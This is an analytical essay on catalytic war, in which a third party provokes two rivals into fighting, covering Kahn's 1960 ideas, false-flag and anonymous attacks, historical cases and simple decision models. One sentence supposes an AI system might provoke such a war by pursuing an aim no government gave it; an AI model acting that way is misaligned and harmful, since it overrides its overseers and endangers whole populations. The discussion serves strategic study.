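# Catalytic war: how a third party could provoke conflict between rivals, and what AI changes

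## The Cold War idea of a war started by a third party

A catalytic war is a war between two rivals that a third party, the provoker, deliberately sets off for its own purposes. The provoker might attack one rival, the victim, without leaving any sign of who did it, or make the attack look like the other rival's work, and then stay out of the fighting. American strategists developed the idea around 1960 with a nuclear war between the United States and the Soviet Union in mind, and most of them thought such a war was unlikely to begin this way. Interest has since revived, although many had considered the concept unworkable. Johnson (2021), in *‘Catalytic nuclear war’ in the age of artificial intelligence & autonomy*, argued that a group without nuclear weapons may soon find it easier to provoke a clash between states that have them than to get a bomb of its own, partly because of artificial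 intelligence (AI).

### Kahn's definition and his five routes to war

Herman Kahn, an American nuclear strategist who later founded the Hudson Institute, defined catalytic war in "The Arms Race and Some of Its Hazards", an essay in *Arms Control*, a 1960 special issue of the American Academy of Arts and Sciences' journal *Daedalus*. In such a war, some third party or country would, for its own reasons, "deliberately start a war between the two major powers". Kahn did not present the idea as new, and he went on to describe how people usually discussed it.

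The term "catalytic war" comes from chemistry, where a catalyst speeds up a reaction between other substances without being consumed. The comparison rests on two assumptions. The first is that the rivals already have the weapons and mutual suspicion needed for war, so a weak country could start a war far larger than any it could fight. The second is that the provoker comes through intact, which is much less certain in a thermonuclear war.

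Kahn listed five ways a war might start, roughly from most to least likely in his view. The first was accident, which included false alarms, unauthorised launches and failed switches. Next came the "rationality of irrationality", his name for contests of nerve in which each side commits itself not to back down, wrongly expecting the other to give way. The third was war by calculation, where a government decides that fighting is its least bad choice, and the fourth was escalation, where a crisis or small war grows into a large one. Catalytic war came last because Kahn doubted that any country would accept the risk of provoking one, and doubted that the superpowers would build forces hasty enough to be tricked into it.

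Kahn ranked accidental war as the most likely of the five only because he thought the other four even less likely. He wrote that it would be hard to convince him that the chance of accidental war was above one in ten a year, though he regarded even one in a hundred as unsatisfactory. (At one in a hundred a year, the chance of at least one such war within fifty years is about 40 per cent.) He also thought that nobody could estimate the figure realistically.

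Kahn's categories overlap too, as he admitted, and catalytic war overlaps with the rest more than any of them do with each other. It identifies who started the trouble, while the other four are mostly about how trouble turns into war. In one of Kahn's examples of an accident, an American submarine mistakenly launches some of its Polaris nuclear missiles at the United States. Soviet observers see nuclear explosions on American soil, cannot tell who caused them, and may decide that waiting for the American reaction is too dangerous. The Americans may know exactly what happened and still feel pressure to strike, because they cannot be sure what the Soviets believe. If the submarine instead belonged to a third country and fired on purpose, the Soviet reasoning would be the same, but the American position would be worse, because the Americans would no longer know that the Soviets were innocent.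 A third party can therefore use any path that leads from an accident to a war, if it can imitate the accident well enough.

Other strategists ranked the dangers differently but did not rank catalytic war any higher. In *On Escalation and Deterrence*, Ithiel de Sola Pool (1961), a political scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, complained that writers on deterrence concentrated on the deliberate nuclear strike and added accidental and catalytic war only as afterthoughts. He wanted to correct the neglect of escalation, which he considered by far the most important route to war and which Kahn had ranked fourth.

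### Ambitious and desperate provokers

Kahn divided provokers by motive. One type is the ambitious third nation, which ranks third, fourth or fifth in the international order and wants to rank higher. If the top two powers destroy each other, it moves up two places without fighting either. Kahn said this was the version of catalytic war people usually had in mind, but he did not find it plausible.

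Kahn took the desperate third nation more seriously, calling it "much more likely and important". Such a nation has a problem that it thinks only a larger war can solve. Kahn imagined India losing a war against China. If the Indians could induce the United States to strike China and Russia, their problem would be over, and they would consider any method of doing so as good as any other. Kahn did not specify a method. The obvious candidate is a nuclear explosion in an American city, arranged so that suspicion fell on Beijing or Moscow.

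His other example reverses the alliances. The Chinese are hard pressed, perhaps over Formosa (now usually called Taiwan), and tell the Russians that China will attack the United States the next day. They say Russia might as well join in, because the Americans will strike it in any case. China is open about its plan and relies on the Americans to treat the two communist powers as one enemy. So a desperate provoker may be able to draw in a stronger ally without deceiving anybody about who fired first, by leaving that ally no way to stay out.

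Kahn conceded that both stories sound somewhat implausible as he told them, though he thought one could devise better ones. He also suggested a wider definition, under which a war is catalytic whenever a nation uses military or diplomatic power to draw in larger nations or to widen a conflict. He counted the First World War as an example. In his account, Serbia and Austria set off the war, and Russia's defensive mobilisation triggered Germany's. This definition is so broad that it covers almost any war that spreads through alliances.

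### Two cities and no return address

Two years later, Kahn gave more attention to anonymous attacks. *Some Problems in the Near Future* (Kahn, 1962), an extract from his book *Thinking About the Unthinkable*, discusses ten dangers of a world in which many states own nuclear weapons. The tenth is headed "Catalytic and Anonymous War". Kahn wrote that many nations would then be able to worsen an existing crisis or trigger a war between two others, and that some would feel pressure to do so.

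He asked how a nation should react if it had just lost two cities to missiles from Polaris-type submarines. In his scenario, several countries own such submarines, and presumably nobody can tell which of them fired. A missile launched from a fixed site on land can be traced to the country that launched it, but a submarine in the open ocean could belong to any country that has them.

Kahn added that having one country as the obvious suspect may make the attack even less dangerous for a third power to carry out, because the victim's existing enemy serves as cover. The worst time to suffer an anonymous attack is therefore during a crisis, when the victim already has a culprit in mind. This fits with Kahn's remark about aggravating a crisis under way.

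Kahn thought that private groups, as well as states, might use suitcase-sized bombs to provoke a war between two nations. He also considered what would happen if nuclear weapons or their components became ordinary articles of commerce, as they might if industry began to use nuclear explosives for peaceful purposes. At a price of about $100,000, which he thought not at all implausible, almost any fanatical member of the middle class in an advanced country could save up all or much of the money. That market never developed. Kahn was describing where he thought the world was heading, and he guessed that the system would reach its breaking point in perhaps thirty or forty years.

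### Why the spread of nuclear weapons made the fear topical

When only the United States and the Soviet Union had nuclear weapons, the only plausible foreign source of an unexplained nuclear explosion in either country was the other. A catalytic nuclear attack requires at least one more owner of nuclear weapons, and by 1960 there were two. Britain had tested a bomb in 1952, and France followed in February 1960. Officials in Washington had expected this and spoke of the "fourth country" problem. According to the National Security Archive, which publishes declassified American documents, the first in a long series of intelligence estimates on the subject dates from June 1957.

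Forecasters expected the number of countries able to build nuclear weapons to rise steeply. Paul Doty, a Harvard chemist who wrote on the smaller powers in the same issue of Daedalus, drew on a 1958 study by a group of scientists. They concluded that twelve countries, including France, were technically able to begin a successful weapons programme in the near future and that eight more could follow shortly. The twenty included Belgium, Canada, Poland, Sweden, Switzerland, India and Japan. Doty expected at least six others to be ready a decade later. In 1962, New Left Review carried a similar prediction by the novelist and scientist C. P. Snow that twelve countries would be able to make fissionable material by 1965.

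These forecasts were about which countries could build nuclear bombs, and most of those countries never did. Of the twenty on Doty's list, only France, China and India built them. Israel, South Africa, Pakistan and North Korea also built bombs later but were not on the list. Still, a strategist in 1960 had no reason to count on so much restraint. Doty feared that the leaders of many countries would one day have nuclear weapons without the sense of responsibility he credited to the existing nuclear powers. He called the result atomic chaos, "where the attacked might not even know the attacker".

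Doty also touched on the case of a desperate country that provokes a crisis to draw in a protector. He thought it unreasonable to expect a small national nuclear force to guarantee American involvement, but he counted the risk that a country might use its weapons this way as a source of instability.

The spread of nuclear weapons has a mixed effect on a provoker's prospects, which writers of the period did not make clear. Each new nuclear state is a possible provoker but also another suspect, and a victim with ten suspects has less reason to settle on its main rival than a victim with two. A provoker is most likely to succeed when enough states have nuclear weapons for it to hide among them, and when one of those states is so clearly the most likely enemy that the victim hardly considers the others.

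### Retaliation, warning and the pressure to strike first

A few features of nuclear forces explain why a state might respond quickly to an unexplained attack, before finding out who made it. The foundation is deterrence, which means discouraging an attack by threatening to punish the attacker. Between nuclear powers, the punishment is nuclear retaliation, and the threat works only if the weapons needed to carry it out would survive the enemy's strike.

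Albert Wohlstetter, an analyst at the RAND Corporation, which did research for the American military, argued in *The Delicate Balance of Terror* (1958) that deterrence depends on the ability to strike second, not on the number of bombers and missiles a country has. One outdated atomic bomb from an obsolete aircraft might destroy many modern jets and missiles on the ground. The threat to retaliate is empty unless the retaliatory force can operate safely and affordably in peacetime, survive the attack, receive a decision to retaliate, reach enemy territory, get through the air defences, and destroy its target despite shelters and evacuation.

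Kahn used simple arithmetic to show how badly a force could fail at the second stage. America's nuclear bombers belonged to Strategic Air Command, which operated from about fifty home bases. In his example, the Soviets secretly acquire three hundred missiles and aim six at each base, and each missile has an even chance of working. A base survives only if all six fail, which is one chance in 64. Kahn put the chance that every base would be destroyed at better than even. His figures actually give about 45 per cent, with a further 36 per cent chance that exactly one base survives, so the force would still probably lose all its bases or all but one.

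There are two ways to address this weakness. One is early warning, in which radar detects the incoming attack and the bombers or missiles leave before it lands. New Left Review put the time available at less than fifteen minutes, and opened its article with a New York Times report of a false alarm. On 24 November 1961, during the Berlin crisis, an electronic system failed at the control centre of North American air defence. For four minutes it seemed that the United States might be under nuclear attack. Strategic Air Command alerted its stations around the world, and crews rushed aircraft loaded with hydrogen bombs on to the runways. The commander suspected a signal failure and did not alert the president.

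The other remedy is a survivable force, one that can absorb a first strike and still retaliate. Its owner can bury missiles under concrete, keep them moving, or hide them at sea in submarines. A government with such a force can wait for better information, which is why Schelling (1960), in *Meteors, Mischief, and War*, saw it as a protection against mischief as well as accident. But submarines can also be used to provoke a war, as in Kahn's anonymous attack.

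A government that cannot risk waiting may turn to pre-emption, which means striking first because it believes the other side is about to strike. The University of Illinois' *Some Nuclear War Terms and Definitions* distinguishes this from preventive war, which answers an attack that might come some day rather than one that is imminent or under way. Kahn described how each side might strike without wanting war, or believing that the other wants it, because it expects the other to strike out of the same fear. He insisted that neither side has miscalculated in such a case, since each side's fear gives the other good reason to be afraid.

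The last term, attribution, means both the process of working out who carried out an attack and the resulting judgement. In a false alarm, the uncertainty is about whether an attack is happening at all. In Kahn's scenario, the destruction of two cities leaves no doubt that an attack has happened, and the victim must work out who did it. Evidence of who was responsible takes time to collect, but fear of a second attack presses the victim to decide before that evidence is available.

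### The argument in four premises

With these terms the case for taking catalytic war seriously can stand as a chain of four claims.

1. Some third party has a motive to set the two rivals fighting, has the means to do it, and accepts the risk.
2. The victim blames its rival.
3. The victim strikes the rival before anyone finds the error.
4. The rival strikes back, and the fighting grows.

A provoker who relies on deception needs all four claims to be true. If each had a 50% chance of being true, given the ones before it, all four would be true one time in sixteen. That figure is an illustration, not an estimate, but it shows how a danger can seem plausible at every step and still be improbable overall. Kahn's doubts in 1960 concerned the first and third claims. His 1962 scenario of an anonymous submarine strengthens the second claim and part of the first, since a provoker who expects to stay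 hidden has less to fear. The Formosa story doesn't need the second claim, because the Americans in it correctly identify their attacker and also blame its ally.

The claims also depend on one another. A provoker decides whether to act by guessing how the victim and the rival will behave, so its willingness to act, the first claim, depends on whether it expects the other three to hold. If the victim has a survivable force and a reputation for checking before it retaliates, the provoker can expect to take a terrible risk without starting a war.

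## Which provocations count as catalytic

Kahn's narrow definition of catalytic war, a war that a third party starts on purpose, describes a distinct danger, while his wide definition covers almost any quarrel that spreads through alliances. Three conditions make the narrow definition precise enough to classify real events.

1. The provoker stands outside both rivals and takes orders from neither.
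2. The provoker acts in order to make the rivals fight each other, or fight harder than they already are.
3. The war comes about through the victim's response. The provoker commits a hostile act, the victim holds its rival responsible, and the victim decides to strike. The provoker can try to predict that decision but cannot make it.

A provocation can be catalytic even if the provoker wants the war only as a means to something else. In Kahn's example, India wants a larger war so that it will be rescued from China. The provoker can also act openly, as in the Formosa story, and doesn't have to be a state. Kahn thought private groups could provoke such a war, and an AI system might also do so if it pursued an aim neither government had given it.

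Herbert Lin, a specialist in technology policy at the US National Research Council, gave a similar definition in *Escalation Dynamics and Conflict Termination in Cyberspace* (2012), which describes four ways a conflict can escalate. Escalation is deliberate when one side intensifies the conflict for a purpose, and inadvertent when one side takes a step it considers mild but the other considers grave. It is accidental when an operation has direct effects that nobody ordered, such as a weapon hitting the wrong target. It is catalytic when a third party "succeeds in provoking" two others into fighting.

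In Lin's example, Party C attacks Party A and makes the attack appear to come from Party B. A retaliates against B, and B believes that A has attacked it without provocation. C has to deceive only A, because B is right that it did nothing to deserve the attack. A would expect B to deny responsibility even if B were guilty.

Under Lin's wording, a provocation counts as catalytic only if it succeeds. If the victim sees through the trick, or responds with only a diplomatic protest, the provocation was an attempt. This makes the historical record hard to interpret, because if a provocation worked perfectly, historians might have recorded the result as an ordinary war between two enemies.

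### Pretexts staged by one of the rivals

On 31 August 1939, SS men posing as Poles seized the German radio station at Gleiwitz and broadcast a message in Polish. Germany invaded Poland the next morning. On 26 November, shells fell on the Soviet village of Mainila, near the Finnish border. The Soviet government blamed Finland and invaded four days later. Historians generally believe that Soviet forces fired the shells themselves.

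Both incidents were false flags, meaning acts made to look like someone else's work, but neither was catalytic because there was no third party. The leaders who ordered the invasions already wanted war and knew who was behind the incidents. They needed a story for their own citizens and for foreign governments, so finding the true culprit at Gleiwitz could only have discredited that story. In a catalytic war, the deceived people are those who decide whether to fight, so finding the true culprit in time might prevent the war.

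In his 1962 list of dangers, Kahn included an "agent-provocateur" problem, in which he expected nuclear weapons to make staged pretexts easier. Large nations that care about their reputation need an excuse to attack a small one, and it is almost impossible to make a small country look dangerous enough. Once the small country has nuclear missiles, the large one can arrange for it to fire one, or fake the launch. It can then issue ultimatums or disarm the small country by force. Kahn thought that if the staging was good, many people would applaud the large nation for punishing such an irresponsible state.

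A third country could stage the same launch. If the large power blamed the small one and attacked it, the war would be catalytic. The two cases might involve the same missile, crater and public outrage, and differ only in who fired the missile.

Incidents staged by part of a government are harder to classify. In September 1931 officers of Japan's Kwantung Army blew up a stretch of railway near Mukden, blamed the Chinese, and used the explosion as grounds for occupying Manchuria, against the policy of the cabinet in Tokyo. Like a third-party provoker, they drew a government into a conflict it did not want. But they belonged to one of the two sides and commanded the troops who did the fighting, so they did not have to wait for anyone's response. Mukden is therefore better described as a staged pretext. Kahn's essay in Daedalus mentions a more extreme case from fiction, the novel *Red Alert*,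 in which an American general with an incurable illness decides to end the Soviet problem himself and finds a way round the safeguards against an unauthorised attack. Kahn treated that as a form of accidental war.

### Accidents and unintended effects

If no third party intended the conflict, the provocation is only an event that happens to set two rivals fighting. One example is Kahn's scenario of an American submarine that mistakenly fires on its own country.

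For some purposes the distinction does not matter. *A Model For The Probability Of Nuclear War* (Baum, de Neufville and Barrett, 2018) sets out 14 connected scenarios for how a nuclear war could begin. It defines nuclear war as one state attacking another with nuclear weapons, so terrorist, unauthorised and accidental detonations count only if they cause such a war. This is a sensible way to count wars, because the danger after a detonation depends on how governments react.

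Intent matters more before the event, because a provoker can wait for a crisis, choose the target most likely to enrage the victim, and look for gaps in the safeguards. Accidents involve no such planning, so a low rate of dangerous accidents in the past is weak evidence about the danger from deliberate provocation.

Robert Ayson, a strategic studies scholar in New Zealand, used the word "catalytic" without requiring that the attackers intend to start a war between states. His 2010 article, "After a Terrorist Nuclear Attack: Envisaging Catalytic Effects", asked how terrorism might lead to nuclear war between states. Hayes (2018), in *Non-State Terrorism and Inadvertent Nuclear War*, quotes his conclusion that a terrorist attack, especially a nuclear one, "could precipitate a chain of events leading to a massive exchange" between nuclear powers. Ayson thought this "just possible".

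Hayes, who directs the Nautilus Institute, a security research group, moves between the two meanings. He introduces catalytic nuclear attack as a malevolent third party's deliberate attempt to cause a war between two nuclear states, but most of his argument concerns states that are already close to a war they do not want. A terrorist attack then might trigger a false warning, lead a government to misjudge its opponent, or force leaders to decide too quickly. It might also prompt an ally or an enemy to seek revenge or exploit the danger. None of this depends on what the terrorists wanted. It is clearer to follow Ayson and call these results "catalytic effects", and to keep "catalytic war" for the deliberate kind.

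### Proxy war and "bait and bleed"

Proxy wars differ from catalytic wars, although both have at least three parties, at least one of which wants a fight. In a proxy war, a state arms, pays or directs a local force to fight the state's own rival or that rival's allies. The sponsor is already a party to the quarrel, and the local force knows whom it is fighting. The sponsor also keeps some control, since it can send more weapons or cut off the supply. If a catalytic war grows larger than the provoker wanted, the provoker has no supplies to withhold, and the two states might not believe a confession.

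"Bait and bleed" comes much closer to catalytic war. In *The Tragedy of Great Power Politics* (2001), the political scientist John Mearsheimer used the term for a strategy of luring rivals into a long war of attrition with each other while the baiter stays out and keeps its strength. His example is Catherine the Great of Russia, who told her secretary in 1791 that she was racking her brains for a way to push Austria and Prussia into French affairs. She had unfinished business elsewhere and wanted "to have my hands free".

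Catherine's motive fits Kahn's ambitious third nation, and she could not make the decision for Austria or Prussia. But she encouraged them openly. Nobody had attacked Austria in France's name, and the Austrians could weigh the advice knowing it came from Russia. It is also unclear how much her urging achieved, since it was France that declared war on Austria in April 1792. If she had forged French orders for an attack on Vienna, and the Austrians had marched because of them, the war would have been catalytic.

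Kahn's wide definition includes using diplomatic power to draw in larger nations, so it would probably cover Catherine's actual efforts. That obscures a useful distinction between persuading a government to go to war and misleading it about who attacked it. A government that goes to war on a rival's bad advice has made an ordinary policy error, and better evidence about who attacked it would not have helped, because nobody had.

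Mearsheimer uses a separate term, "bloodletting", for prolonging a war that one's rivals began on their own. A third party that does this may be as cynical as one that provokes a war, but it did not start the fighting. Harry Truman, then a senator, recommended something like bloodletting in 1941, suggesting that the United States help whichever of Germany and the Soviet Union was losing.

### Anonymous, false-flag and double-sided attacks

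Provocations that meet all three conditions can look very different to the victim. In an anonymous attack, such as the one by Kahn's unidentified submarine, the provoker leaves the victim to guess who was responsible. The provoker does not need to forge evidence, so there is no forgery for an investigator to discover. But the provoker also cannot steer suspicion, so the method suits rivals who are already inclined to blame each other.

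A false-flag attack includes evidence against the rival, such as a uniform, a recovered weapon, or computer code of a type that the rival's hackers use. Lin thought the anonymity of cyber operations might make false flags easier there than with physical weapons. Planted evidence can direct suspicion towards a particular country, but investigators who prove it was forged have good reason to look for a third party. Some of the evidence may be genuine. If a provoker steals one of the rival's missiles and fires it, investigators can correctly trace the fragments to the country that built it.

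Double-sided provocations hit both rivals and lead each to blame the other. Suppose two hostile navies each lose a warship to an unexplained explosion. If the explosions come several days apart, the first looks like an unprovoked attack and the second like revenge for it. Both governments then have a loss to avenge, and the provoker needs only one of them to retaliate. The method's weakness is that two governments that have both lost a ship and both deny responsibility have a reason to compare evidence, which they would lack if only one had lost a ship.

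Provokers can also use any of these disguises to aggravate an existing crisis. Kahn's 1962 account includes this as well as starting a new war, and Lin's definition of escalation allows for it too, because the conflict may start from any level, including no conflict at all. With forces on alert and leaders expecting an attack, a small incident might be enough to start a war. It would also be harder to tell afterwards whether the provoker had caused a war the rivals would otherwise have avoided, or had mainly changed the date of one they were about to fight anyway.

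### 1914, and allies that drag in their patrons

Kahn counted the First World War as catalytic only under his wide definition. He thought the side that mobilised first was likely to win, so even a defensive mobilisation could spread the war.

The best candidates for a provoker in 1914 are the conspirators who killed Archduke Franz Ferdinand, the heir to the Austro-Hungarian throne, in Sarajevo on 28 June. Gavrilo Princip, who fired the shots, was a Bosnian Serb and an Austro-Hungarian subject, and the group got weapons and help from men in Serbian military intelligence. The conspirators wanted to end Austrian rule over the South Slavs, but there is little evidence that they meant to start a war among the great powers. Austria-Hungary was also partly right to blame people in Serbia, and it took a month to declare war, after securing a promise of German support. It had its own reasons for wanting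 to crush Serbia and hoped that Russia would stay out.

So 1914 fails the test of intent and fits Kahn's category of escalation better. But it shows how quickly a local conflict can spread when governments fear being the last to mobilise. The same mobilisation plans would have been just as dangerous if a third party had planned the assassination to trigger them.

An ally that draws its patron into a war can be a catalyst, depending on how it does so. In Kahn's Formosa story, the American response to China's open attack forces Russia into the war. This meets all three conditions, even though China is fighting too. An ally that asks for help and persuades its patron to send troops does not meet them, because the patron has chosen to fight for its ally, perhaps unwisely, on the basis of facts it could check.

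### Narang's "catalytic" nuclear posture

Vipin Narang, a political scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, gave "catalytic" another meaning. In *Posturing for Peace* (2010), he divided the nuclear postures of regional powers into three types: catalytic, assured retaliation and asymmetric escalation. By his account, Pakistan moved from a catalytic posture to asymmetric escalation in 1998.

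McAllister, Coe and colleagues (2015), in *Roundtable, Volume VII, No. 17*, reviewed the book in which Narang developed the scheme. Coe explained that a state with a catalytic posture intends to use its nuclear weapons mainly to bring in a friendly patron in a dire emergency. Assured retaliation means being able to threaten an enemy's territory even after an all-out attack, and asymmetric escalation means using nuclear strikes to overcome an enemy's conventional forces. In Narang's theory, a state should choose the catalytic posture if it has a strong and reliable patron.

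Coe objected that Narang did not make clear what counted as a reliable patron. Narang classed the United States as one for South Africa, while conceding that the chance of American intervention may have been only slightly above zero. Coe argued that by that standard China, France and India had a reliable patron too, since each could have believed there was a substantial chance that the United States would intervene to stop a severe attack. If Coe is right, Narang's theory predicts poorly which states will adopt a catalytic posture, but the objection does not affect his description of the posture.

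In a catalytic posture, as in catalytic war, a weaker state creates or threatens a nuclear danger to get a stronger one to act, and cannot control what the stronger one does. But the purposes are nearly opposite. A state with a catalytic posture wants its patron to rescue it, preferably by stopping the war, and needs the patron to know who is asking. The two ideas overlap only when the patron must go to war to rescue its client. Kahn's desperate India is in that position, and it goes further than Narang's states because it would use any method to get the Americans to fight.

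Outside powers can restrain rivals even where no state has a catalytic posture. During the standoff between India and Pakistan in 2001 and 2002, several years after Pakistan had given up its catalytic posture, both countries wanted the United States to make the other pull back. The Arms Control Association's *Banking on an Outsider* describes this as contracting out the control of escalation.

### The Lavon affair of 1954

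In the summer of 1954, Israeli military intelligence used a group of Egyptian Jews it had recruited several years earlier to bomb civilian targets in Egypt, some of them British or American owned. According to the Israel Ministry of Defense's *The "Unfortunate" or the Lavon affair*, the targets included cinemas and libraries, and the bombs were timed to go off several hours after closing. The planners wanted the bombings blamed on the Muslim Brotherhood, Egyptian communists, "unspecified malcontents" or "local nationalists".

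Britain was then negotiating its departure from the Suez Canal Zone, where it had its largest military base in the Middle East. Israeli leaders saw the base as a buffer against Egypt and feared that its stores would strengthen the Egyptian army. In *A Truly Unfortunate Business*, the historian Michael Oren called the bombings a harebrained attempt to keep the British there that would have had a negligible chance of success even if the agents had carried out the whole plan.

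The operation was not intended to start a war, although it had other features of a catalytic plot: a third party, a false flag and an intended response by somebody else. The planners wanted British troops to stay where they were, and there is no sign that they wanted those troops to fight Egypt. They also chose scapegoats inside Egypt rather than the Egyptian government. The bombs would suggest that Cairo could not keep order, which was a reason for Britain to keep its base but hardly a reason to attack Egypt. The affair is better evidence that states will use false flags against friendly powers than that they will try to start wars between other states.

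It also shows how hard it can be to establish intent. Egypt caught the group, tried its members and sentenced two of them to death. In Israel, the head of military intelligence said that the defence minister, Pinhas Lavon, had given him the order verbally, but Lavon denied knowing about it. Prime Minister Moshe Sharett, who seems not to have known of the operation, appointed a two-man commission, which could not determine who was telling the truth. An outside government would struggle to establish the purpose of the order when Israel's own investigators could not establish who gave it.

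A war did follow. *The Lavon Affair* (Weiss, 2013) traces a chain of events from the trial to an Israeli raid on Gaza that killed 39 Egyptians, and from there to an Egyptian arms deal with the Soviet Union. Britain and the United States responded by withdrawing their promised support for the Aswan Dam, Egypt nationalised the Suez Canal, and in 1956 Israel, France and Britain invaded. Even if each event led to the next, this was not a catalytic war. Israel, the provoker, fought in it on the same side as Britain, and several governments made large decisions along the way, so no one planting a bomb in a library in 1954 could have planned the war.

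### Terrorist attacks between India and Pakistan

When militants based in Pakistan attack a target in India, the classification depends on who directed them and what they wanted. If Pakistan's security services ordered the attack, it was an act of proxy war. There is no third party, and India is right to blame Pakistan. If the group acted alone and hoped India would retaliate against Pakistan, the attack was a catalytic provocation. If it acted alone for some other purpose, such as weakening Indian rule in Kashmir, any resulting war would be a catalytic effect in Ayson's sense.

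Real groups may not fit any of these categories well. A state can fund a group without choosing its targets, and members of the same group can disagree about whether they want a war. Militants might also attack to wreck peace talks, knowing that this could lead to fighting but not much caring whether it did. Under a strict reading, their attack would not be catalytic, because they accepted the risk of war but did not act in order to cause one. A court would have trouble applying this distinction even with the attackers in custody.

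India has to decide on its response with much less information than that. Ganguly wrote in *Terminating the Interminable* that the groups can wreak havoc between the two countries whether or not Pakistan's security establishment controls them. The Nautilus Institute's *Escalation Dynamics Under the Nuclear Shadow* recounts how Indian responses to terrorism grew more intense over three crises between 2016 and 2025. That pattern gives a group that wants a war more reason to expect an attack to start one.

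## Why a third party would take the risk

A government that tries to start a war between two nuclear powers risks its own survival. Either rival might find out who was responsible and retaliate, or the war might spread to the provoker. In Daedalus, Kahn wrote that the risks were so great that he found it difficult to believe any country could "make and carry out such a decision". Carrying it out is also hard because the government needs submariners, engineers and officials who will go along with the plan and keep quiet afterwards.

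Kahn thought a country's willingness to take risks depended on what it already had. He regarded the United States and the Soviet Union as satisfied powers and worried more about a rich, technically able country that was "desperate or ambitious enough to gamble all", like Germany in 1933. He was discussing who might build a Doomsday Machine, a hypothetical device that would wipe out humanity in response to an attack, but the same temperament would suit a provoker. He also believed that hardly any leader would start a nuclear war for gain, but might well do so if staying at peace looked even more dangerous. This helps explain why he found desperate provokers more believable than ambitious ones.

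### A worked example

Suppose a provoker gains G if the war breaks out and loses L if either rival identifies it. It puts the chance of war at p and the chance of identification at q, and the attempt itself costs T. Trying is worthwhile only if

pG > qL + T

With invented values of G = 10, L = 100, p = 0.05 and q = 0.2, the expected gain is 0.5 and the expected loss is 20, forty times as large, even before counting T. The table shows how changing some of these values affects the result.

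| Change to the example | Expected gain (pG) | Expected loss (qL) | Worth trying? |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5 | 20 | No |
| War is certain to follow (p = 1) | 10 | 20 | No |
| Near-perfect disguise (q = 0.002) | 0.5 | 0.2 | Yes, if T is below 0.3 |
| Punishment barely hurts (L = 2) | 0.5 | 0.4 | Yes, if T is below 0.1 |
| Prize fifty times as large (G = 500) | 25 | 20 | Yes, if T is below 5 |
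| A crisis and a good disguise (p = 0.5, q = 0.04) | 5 | 4 | Yes, if T is below 1 |

Better odds of starting a war are not enough to make the plan worthwhile, because even a certain gain of 10 is smaller than an expected loss of 20. A better disguise could be enough, but with the other values unchanged it would have to bring q below 0.005, or one chance in 200. Few planners could honestly be that confident that foreign investigators would not discover their role. In a crisis, p is higher, so the disguise doesn't have to be as good.

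The example so far leaves out the harm that the war itself would do to the provoker. Call that harm H. The condition becomes

p(G − H) > qL + T

If H is larger than G, the provoker should not act even if nobody could trace the attack. With H = 15 and q = 0, the attempt has an expected value of −0.25 before its cost. This is a serious problem for Kahn's ambitious third nation. The obvious candidates in 1960 were Britain, France and China, and each was allied to one of the superpowers. The American nuclear war plan completed that December assigned weapons to targets in China as well as the Soviet Union, so a Chinese government that provoked a war between the superpowers might not have survived to benefit from its higher standing.

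Treating L as fixed is also too simple, because identification probably hurts the provoker most after a failed plot, when both rivals are intact and have a common enemy. At p = 0.05, 19 attempts in 20 fail. A low T allows a provoker to keep trying, but each attempt could leave more evidence.

### A state that is already losing

For a state that is losing a war, doing nothing is costly too. Let 100 stand for the state's complete destruction and D for the damage it expects from defeat. If the larger war rescues it, it saves D. If one of the rivals identifies it and destroys it, it loses only 100 − D more than it was going to lose anyway. Leaving T aside, and assuming that the rescue is complete, the state should gamble if

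pD > q(100 − D)

With p = 0.05 and q = 0.2, D has to be above 80, so only a state facing near-annihilation would take the gamble. If p rises to 0.2, D only has to be above 50. Defeat is rarely that bad for a whole country, but it may be for its rulers, who make the decision and might expect prison or execution.

Desperate states can usually try something safer before provoking a war between others. India lost a war to China in 1962, two years after Kahn imagined such a defeat. That November, its prime minister, Jawaharlal Nehru, asked President Kennedy directly for American air support, and China declared a ceasefire within days. India had no nuclear weapons, so the case is weak evidence of its restraint. But a direct request carried none of the risks of a deception, and a plot would make sense only if a government thought such requests were hopeless.

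### Groups with no territory to retaliate against

L is smaller for armed groups than for states because armed groups have no cities for a victim to bomb. But they can still lose leaders, money and recruits, and many depend on a host government that could turn against them. In *Deterring Terrorism*, Trager and Zagorcheva (2006) argued that deterrence can work against terrorists, and treated the belief that terrorists are irrational as a key objection to answer.

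Most groups also want things that a great war would destroy. In *The Strategies of Terrorism* (2006), Andrew Kydd and Barbara Walter found that of the 42 groups then on the US State Department's list of foreign terrorist organisations, 31 wanted to replace a government and 19 wanted territory, with some wanting both. Lashkar-e-Taiba, for example, wanted to drive India out of Kashmir and join Kashmir to Pakistan, but a nuclear war between India and Pakistan would devastate both Kashmir and Pakistan.

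Such groups can still benefit from retaliation. In the strategy that Kydd and Walter call provocation, a group goads a government into harming civilians in the group's home territory in order to win over moderates there. For a group using this strategy, part of L becomes a gain. Al-Qaida's leader, Osama bin Laden, boasted in 2004 that it had been "easy for us to provoke" George W. Bush's administration.

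But the strategy works only against a government capable of what Kydd and Walter call middling brutality. A government willing to commit genocide would destroy the people the group hopes to recruit, and nuclear retaliation could do the same. Such a group therefore has reason to want a crisis or a limited war but to fear a nuclear war, and the conflict it provokes could escalate into one.

### Movements that want a catastrophe

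None of these restraints applies to a movement that wants the disaster itself, because it counts H as a benefit, and punishment means little to people who expect the world to end. Of the 42 organisations, Kydd and Walter recorded such an aim for only one, the Japanese religious movement Aum Shinrikyo, which wanted to seize power in Japan and "hasten the Apocalypse". They warn that the list is not representative of all terrorist groups, so one in 42 is not a reliable rate, but it suggests that the aim is rare.

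Aum's record also shows that a group's means can fall far short of its ambitions. The movement had plenty of money and trained scientists. In March 1995 its members released the nerve agent sarin on the Tokyo subway and killed more than a dozen people. Police raided its premises two days later. Its leaders seem to have expected the raid and hoped to disrupt it, not to start a war between two countries. A group like this might accept any risk and still lack a way to make one nuclear power attack another.

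### Provocation by a known extremist

Donald Kobe's *A theory of catalytic war* appeared in the Journal of Conflict Resolution as early as 1962, the year Kahn published his scenario of two lost cities. In two more recent models, both from the study of extremists and terrorism, the provoker does not have to hide.

Sandeep Baliga and Tomas Sjöström, in *The Strategy of Manipulating Conflict* (2012), began with two leaders, A and B, who each choose between an aggressive action, such as sending troops to a disputed border, and a peaceful one. Each wants the other to be peaceful. Aggression has a cost, c, which varies from leader to leader, and neither leader knows the other's. A leader who is aggressive towards a peaceful opponent gains μ, and one who is peaceful towards an aggressive opponent loses d. If r is the chance that the other side will be aggressive, the advantage of aggression over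 peace is

μ − c + (d − μ)r

When d is larger than μ, fear feeds on itself: the more likely a leader thinks an attack is, the more attractive aggression becomes.

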